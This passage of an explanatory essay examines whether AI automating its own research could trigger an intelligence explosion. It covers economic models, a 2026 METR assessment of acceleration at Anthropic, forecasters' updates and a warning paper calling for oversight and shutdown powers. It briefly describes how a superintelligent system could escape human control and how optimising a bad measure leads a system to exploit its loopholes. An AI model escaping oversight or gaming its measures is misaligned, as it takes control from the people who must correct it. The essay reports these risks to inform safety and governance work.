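The returns ratio also doesn't determine how far the process could go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ran simulations that include a limit on software efficiency. They set the limit by interviewing people about how far AI could improve on the brain's efficiency and asking reviewers to check the results. In the comments, one of the two researchers accepted that a much wider range would be fair, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

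The limit on software improvement strongly affects how much progress fits into a year. Suppose that software would normally double every six months, so a thousandfold improvement would normally take five years. In the table's middle case, AI makes a little over two years of normal progress in the first year, three in the second and six in the third. But if software can improve only a thousandfold, growth stops after 22 months, and no single year contains much more than three years of progress. In the fastest case, a thousandfold improvement takes ten months, and a millionfold improvement, normally ten years of progress, takes about ten days longer.

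### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

The derivation assumes that research needs only labour, but AI researchers also need computing power, because they test their ideas by training systems. A software-only loop keeps adding researchers but adds no chips, so the researchers may end up waiting to run experiments.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If *σ* is above 1, researchers with few chips can largely compensate by choosing and designing their experiments better. If *σ* is below 1, extra labour cannot raise research output beyond a fixed ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves. They consider that fairly implausible.

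But a ceiling can be low or extremely high. Suppose that labour and compute start out equally important, and that labour then grows while compute stays fixed:

| *σ* | Research output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times | 4 times |
| 0.89 | 7 times | About 270 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No ceiling |

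At 0.5 the bottleneck would stop an explosion almost immediately, but at 0.89 AI could transform research long before reaching the ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, researchers' pay rose relative to the price of computing power. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu found that they did, and estimated *σ* at 2.58.

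A second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current systems. These experiments get more expensive every year, even though chips may get cheaper, because the largest systems are growing faster than chip prices are falling. In this version, the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

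So the same data imply either almost no bottleneck or an almost complete one. Whitfill and Wu say both results held up qualitatively in their robustness checks, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, though the table suggests that 0.89 and 1 differ only modestly in practice.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on compute for research, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training. This assumption especially weakens the second version, where it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The one-third figure came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate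 that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%.

The disagreement depends on whether small experiments predict what will happen in large systems. Forethought expects better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would ease the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the bottleneck remains because better algorithms also increase the size of the systems that experiments have to match. But if AIs became better than human researchers at extrapolating from small experiments, they could get more research out of the same chips.

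Some evidence supports the sceptics. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly in bigger training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon stop benefiting from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large systems because they expected to have more compute every year. In that case, researchers with a fixed supply of compute might find different ones.

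### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to find the next. Real systems improve in steps, because somebody has to think of a change, test it and often train a new system before the gain can feed back into research. Ord's 2026 paper shows that the length of this cycle, the generation time, determines whether growth can become infinite.

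Suppose a system's efficiency, *A*, starts at 1 and follows the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time measured in generations. If *A* grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one generation. If the system instead adds *A*² only at the end of each generation, *A* has only doubled by that point. It goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but every value is finite.

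A true blow-up requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Halving it each time, as in Solomonoff's series, is fast enough. But if the generations take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the generation number), the first hundred take about five years, the first thousand take seven and a half, and the total grows without limit. The size of the gain in each generation hardly matters, provided that the gains add up without limit.

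In a continuous model, a quantity can also grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Ord's example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, which might apply if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. Such growth is a narrow special case in continuous models, but it is the default when improvement comes in discrete steps.

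Ord doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the program that gives a model its instructions and tools) in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system. Better pretraining takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Forethought argues that better algorithms also shorten training runs. Ord expects training times to fall for a while and then reach a minimum.

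This limits the fastest case in the earlier table, where the fifth doubling takes about three weeks and the tenth about four days. If every significant improvement needs a month of training, the smooth curve becomes unrealistic around the fourth doubling.

The lack of a blow-up is not very reassuring, though. If each generation makes AI 10% better, AI improves about threefold a year with one generation a month, and about 140-fold with one a week. Ord expects a plausible explosion to begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the time between generations, continue for a time at a much faster steady rate, and level off as it approaches some limit.

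### How close the loop was in 2026

The equations for the software-only loop assume that AI has already taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no increase in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because ideas could be getting harder to find too quickly, and it isn't strictly required either.

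They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying its links together. Each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The links are:

1. how much efficiency grows when research effort grows, which is the returns ratio,
2. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

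If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If the returns ratio is 1, doubling efficiency must also double research effort to keep growth steady. This happens if each of the 4.5 points increases research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9%. They base this on a reported fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff over a period in which the company's best public models gained 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

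Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it is sensitive to its inputs. One estimate they list, from February 2026, has efficiency growing tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. If research effort still triples, the returns ratio is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But the fourfold gain is very likely too high, since it comes from employees' own impressions and labour is only one part of research. Research effort may also be more than tripling each year now that companies use so much compute to run coding agents, and faster growth would lower the returns ratio. I think the 9% figure is most useful as a baseline for later measurements. They expect it to rise, because recent model improvements have added more to research than earlier ones did.

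Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training has two equally expensive stages, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, but making it free cuts the total by only 50%. Progress would come in a "growth spurt" and then stall until AI could improve the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI is better at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, than at work like designing new architectures.

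AI could become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at everything else, because the self-improvement loop needs only the skills that go into AI research. A company could therefore have an accelerating loop and systems that were superhuman at mathematics and programming, while progress in messier kinds of work remained slow. This would be an explosion according to the models' equations, but the systems would not be superintelligent.

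In another, slower loop, better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. This loop could sustain acceleration even if software research alone could not. It is much harder to hide because it involves customers, investors and construction sites.

### What smooth equations leave out

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his 2023 report, Davidson asked whether human-level AI would be "a bolt from the blue" or would follow years of AI that was nearly as capable. His model can't settle this, because it assumes that capabilities rise continuously with compute and research. Forethought also stresses that its argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. This strengthens the case for a fast takeoff, since the argument works even if Christiano was right about continuity. But an argument that assumes smooth progress provides no evidence against a hidden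 threshold.

Davidson considered jumps in AI progress separately and found the specific arguments for them unconvincing. He still gave about a 6% chance to a substantial jump near the human level, equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. Mostly because of this possibility, he used his own judgement to set the probability of a takeoff in under a year about ten percentage points higher than in his simulations.

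The framework also assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current methods. Byrnes instead expects it to come from a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. Data on the efficiency of language models can't show how quickly such an algorithm would improve.

Even if progress is perfectly smooth, developers could be surprised by its speed. In the first two cases of the earlier table, the first four doublings take these times:

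| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 (slows down) | 3.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.4 months | 3.7 months |
| *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 (speeds up) | 3.0 months | 2.8 months | 2.6 months | 2.4 months |

A company with noisy measurements might need most of a year to tell these apart. Ord goes further, concluding that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless researchers already know the general form of the equation. He would still count a returns ratio above 1 as some evidence of an explosion. He suggests that companies should also track their generation times and perhaps be required to report them.

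The choice of measure can also cause false alarms. If a system's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 100%, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity. Yet the system has only become more reliable at tasks it could already do almost every time. Ord warns that the popular "time horizon" measure from the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, has a similar weakness. It could in principle become infinite while AI still lacked abilities that people have.

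Developers would still know that AI was doing their research, despite this uncertainty. In these models the loop becomes strong because companies hand over more of the work, and those companies can count the tasks, the compute and the remaining human hours. But they could easily be wrong about whether the next doubling will take longer than the last.

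## 2026: measurements of self-improvement inside the laboratories

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at the company from 12 August to 29 October and was equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out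 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

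METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
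| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings nearly two years of progress. METR suggests that the other figure, 1.4, may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast, and that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

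All these figures cover well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but the researchers METR interviewed described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

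Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but not the main reasons for believing that AI caused it or that it will continue. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled either question.

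### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why with a three-step calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR, but did not take part in the assessment or see its full version.

**From overall progress to algorithms.** Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so all of the acceleration had to come from algorithms. If algorithms used to account for half of progress, they must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If they used to account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. The next step uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the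 size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

**From algorithms to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, so progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute also stays on its old path, labour has to rise 4 to 9 times, which is the square of the speed-up.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose a company used to find ten useful improvements a year and hired just enough people to cope with the growing difficulty. If it speeds up to 25 a year in January, it will reach the following year's harder problems before the end of May, long before the following year's recruits arrive. AI has to make up the shortfall, which grows every month. Cotra therefore suggests that AI's contribution is now perhaps tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher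 or lower.

The answer is very sensitive to METR's estimate. Applying the first two steps to other values, without Cotra's extra allowance for uncertainty, gives these results:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
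| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

All the values in the first column are within the range that would not surprise METR, yet the labour they require varies by a factor of about ten. The labour required also depends on the square root. If experiments mattered more than labour, researchers would need an even larger speed-up to achieve the same progress.

A tenfold increase here is equivalent to every researcher doing everything ten times faster, including meetings and thinking. It differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained this much by hiring any number of people.

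The tenfold estimate is a remarkable claim about a company whose AI still cannot do the most important work alone. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, but people are poor judges of such gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. METR thought even those figures might be too high. The staff's reports are therefore weak support for the tenfold estimate.

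### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code implies. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could finish at most twice as many projects, because each would still need the same amount of other work.

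Kwa uses this to argue that AI can more than double research output, although it may look like an argument that doubling is the limit. Twice as many projects would need only twice as much code, and Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much. If the new code is as useful as the old, the other half of the job cannot be a strict bottleneck. Researchers must be using the extra code in place of some other work, for instance by testing five versions of an idea when they would once have thought hard about which one to test.

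If coding and other work combine in the same way as labour and compute in Cotra's model, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa finds that every standard model implies more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Most of the doubt concerns the code, because AI systems may write longer programs than people do, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. If the eightfold increase were worth only a threefold one, the same formula would give a gain of 1.7 times. One reader of Kwa's note said the extra code let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones only about as often as before.

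Anthropic found a similar limit in its own research. Its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained when it had to choose the goals. Kwa's figure and Cotra's could both be right, since Kwa's applies to the spring, covers only coding agents and is a minimum. For both to be right, though, the researchers' speed-up would have had to grow a great deal by October.

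### How much of the acceleration came from AI

If AI caused 80% of a speed-up of 1.9 times, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but compute for research is separate.

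Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute both double, the extra labour makes progress about 1.46 times as fast and the extra compute about 1.37 times as fast, which together double it. Someone who overlooked the extra compute would credit AI with the whole doubling.

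The same correction would reduce Cotra's labour estimate. If Anthropic's experimental compute had risen to twice its expected level, the 4- to 9-fold increase in the second step would fall to 2- to 4.5-fold. That range would be closer to Kwa's figure and more consistent with AI that still depends on people to set its direction.

It is fair to say that AI indirectly caused the acceleration at Anthropic, since the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive. The indirect route matters to the forecast because this loop needs more chips every time the researchers speed up, whereas a software-only loop has to run on a fixed stock. Progress could still be fast while money and chips last, but it could not accelerate unnoticed inside one building.

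The size of the acceleration is also in doubt. Much of the early evidence came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes as a jump of more than eight months' progress in two months. The article suggests that Mythos may have been larger than the trend predicted, in which case progress would slow again with later models. Anthropic might also optimise its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones.

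Later results count against the idea of a temporary jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and little other change in the rate. Including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, so the newer models had kept up the faster pace. However, these results don't resolve the concern about internal benchmarks, because the newer models' scores come from the same index.

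### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic had already written a rule for this situation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the set of commitments that links its safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
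2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

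In the autumn, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

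METR's estimate doesn't quite measure what the policy describes. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress had run at 1.2 times that average for one long stretch, double the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest rate. It is also unclear whether AI has to account for the whole doubling. If it does, a contribution of 1.7 times is not enough.

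Other parts of the wording favour Cotra. The company need only *expect* progress to reach twice the old rate, and the cause need only be plausible. A company that measures a 1.9-fold speed-up and knows of no obstacle to further acceleration should probably expect to reach twofold. The two sides are not far apart, since "already" and "imminently" may differ by only a few months.

The dispute also shows how hard it is to use a speed-up as a tripwire. The confidence interval on METR's main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company could be well above or well below a threshold of 2 without knowing it. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, concluding that the company had not adequately supported its case. METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey, and said that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration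 before AI had fully automated the research.

### Faster progress and accelerating progress

Doubling the rate of progress is very different from the explosion in the accidental scenario. If superintelligence were ten years away at the old pace, it would be five years away at twice that pace. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes the speed-up compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces even better AI.

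A single estimate of the rate of progress can't show whether progress is accelerating. A company that works at twice the old rate all year makes two years' worth of progress, and so does one that starts the year at the old rate and steadily accelerates to three times that rate. If the same patterns continue, the first company makes another two years' worth in the following year and the second makes four. METR's figure is compatible with either pattern. The rise in the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 as newer models came in is a slight sign of continuing acceleration, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

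Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He moved strongly towards thinking that AI would soon automate its own research, because it was better at the work than he had realised and was improving faster. He moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. To explain the difference, he divides the loop into three stages:

- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** This stage looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate increase in capability had led to a large increase in labour.
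- **More labour produces more research effort.** Progress had roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in compute, which counts against the view that experiments are a strict bottleneck. The bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson had always thought that more likely.
- **More research effort makes AI more capable.** Some recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that happened to be easy to improve. He considers this stage a little stronger than before.

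If Tadepalli is right, the evidence for the second stage is weaker, because a company that bought extra compute for its experiments has not shown that it could do without it. A true test of the bottleneck would require research to speed up while compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether its compute stayed on that trend.

A large increase in labour at the first stage is compatible with a loop that is still below the threshold for sustaining itself. Under the model that Cunningham and colleagues used, the loop sustains itself if each point on the capabilities index raises research effort by about 15%, which compounds to tenfold over 16 points. Cotra's estimate is also tenfold, but Anthropic's models have probably gained more than 16 points since AI began to help noticeably. If they had gained 24, for example, the increase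 would be only about 10% per point, slightly more than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues had calculated from the earlier figures.

Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way". He adds that even if progress never accelerates by itself, full automation would make it two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

### From AI research to everything else

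METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, so the loop might produce systems that excel at benchmarks and little else. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers several critics who raised versions of this concern. One of them, a reader called Jim, uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like an explosion. Patel largely accepts this observation, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that a system that can solve famous mathematical problems can't edit the podcast's videos.

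But Patel thinks AI can become good at AI research without being good at most jobs, because it is easy to check whether a research idea works. The resulting improvements would be useful for other tasks too. The transformer was developed to translate text better, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them for many other kinds of work. Patel imagines automated AI researchers making the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in a single year.

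If this is right, Jim's experience is weak evidence against a loop, because ordinary users would notice very little until late in the process. His experience is stronger evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed most work.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that finding a good measure of progress is most of the problem. A system that optimises a bad measure learns to exploit it, and it takes a lot of work to turn a vague goal into one that a machine can pursue without finding loopholes. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. Others could be how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

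These proposals answer only part of the objection. Prediction scores are easy to check, but as Gwern pointed out after the 2021 debate, they don't show what a model can do. Passing the relativity test would be extraordinary, but every system that failed would score zero, so researchers could not use it to tell whether a small change had helped. The video game test is the most promising, since it measures a broad ability and gives a range of scores.

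Wu had also argued that much of AI progress comes from better data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better ways of filtering text and creating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can develop without expertise in any other field. AI that automates their work could therefore improve the data as well.

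The study supports Patel on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It is less informative about later stages, in which developers train models on tasks in law, medicine or office work. Wu's objection is strongest for those tasks, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good result.

### Who expected it

The speed-up surprised several people who study AI progress professionally. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In an earlier Redwood Research article, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt examined a suggestion that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. He took this to mean that Anthropic would be as happy with no AI and employees who did everything four times as fast as it was with Mythos. He thought a gain of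 that size very unlikely, and wrote that he would radically shorten his forecast timelines if he came to believe it.

By his own formula, four times the labour with the same compute would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast. This is a little less than METR's estimate implies, and allowing for ideas getting harder to find would lower it further. If METR is right, and the extra progress didn't come from extra compute for experiments, the condition he set has probably been met.

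The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published its forecasts throughout the year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason for the change was that he now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half months. Another was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage, from three years to one.

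In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly. They had begun to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers, measured as the speed-up minus one, so that a rise from 1.5 times to 2 times counts as one doubling and a rise from 2 to 3 as another. This method makes forecasts depend heavily on the size of the speed-up. Applied to research as a whole, it would place a tenfold gain more than two doublings ahead of a threefold one.

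Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. A company would choose such a system alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*, and called this level of acceleration very unexpected.

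These changes were not fully independent. The forecasters were responding to the same assessment of one company, and had seen none of the evidence that Anthropic removed. Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the draft. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors. The forecasters' agreement shows that well-informed people took METR's judgement seriously, but it doesn't make that judgement more likely to be correct.

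Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. The companies had been describing the acceleration for months. Anthropic had published an estimate that it was at least 1.5 times alongside its model Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, and its private estimate in August had been close to 2 times. The people building the systems therefore understood what was happening better than outside experts did, the reverse of Vinge's story about bewildered researchers. They were still uncertain about what their evidence meant, and could still be wrong about the next year.

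Anthropic has begun to publish some of what it knows. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their compute. The compute figures could help settle Tadepalli's objection. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so partway through METR's visit, before METR had reached any conclusion.

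Outside tests of released models are becoming less informative. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published its own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The best models inside the companies are ahead of the public ones, so developers may know about a change in the pace of progress months before outside tests show it.

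## 2026: how much warning society has had, and what it has done with it

In the accidental scenario, society can't respond in time. That could be because nobody has warned people, because they can't see what is happening inside the AI companies, or because governments act too slowly. By December 2026 a lack of warning was no longer a plausible reason, but the other two still were.

### The warnings

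In 2024 a group of international scientists, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), suggested as a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025) noted that it was still unclear what counts as meaningful approval. An engineer who tells an AI agent to find a faster training method has approved the work, but may not understand the result. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. Experts there disagreed about how likely an extreme acceleration was, but the workshop report called it a potential source of "major strategic surprise" that warranted immediate preparation.

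The most prominent warning came on 28 September 2026, when Chan and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Pachocki and Clark, who work at companies that governments would supervise under the paper's proposals. The paper reports that in August AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

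The paper describes several dangers. AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and mass unemployment could arrive faster than society can adapt. People might have little or no oversight of the research, which makes it more likely that a superintelligent system escapes their control for good. A modest lead could also become a decisive one, and the mere prospect of that might start an international conflict. The recommendations fall into three groups:

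- **Visibility.** Governments should place auditors inside the companies and require reports on how much research AI performs, how fast AI is improving and how the companies spend their research budgets.
- **Control.** Governments should set safety requirements and a speed limit on capabilities, prepare ways to shut down dangerous experiments, and develop the tools to verify an international agreement before they need one.
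- **Preparation.** Society needs emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological attacks, job losses and loss of control, and citizens and institutions need the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

The paper argues that governments should prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because "the window for action may close" once it does. It doesn't predict that one will happen. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles the paper acknowledges, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

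The public is already worried. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers show that the public has heard the general warning, but they are weak evidence of whether people expect AI to speed up its own development, since someone who fears for their job could also think that AI is moving too fast.

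### What cannot wait for better AI

There is a simple argument for doing very little about most of these dangers now. If superintelligent AI has harmful goals, no other preparation will matter. If it has good goals, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could. So people should work on giving AI the right goals and leave everything else until later.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts this argument for some problems. There is little point in spending more on searching for new drugs without AI if AI will soon do it much faster. But other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use a moderately capable system to seize control of a country. The group would then control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

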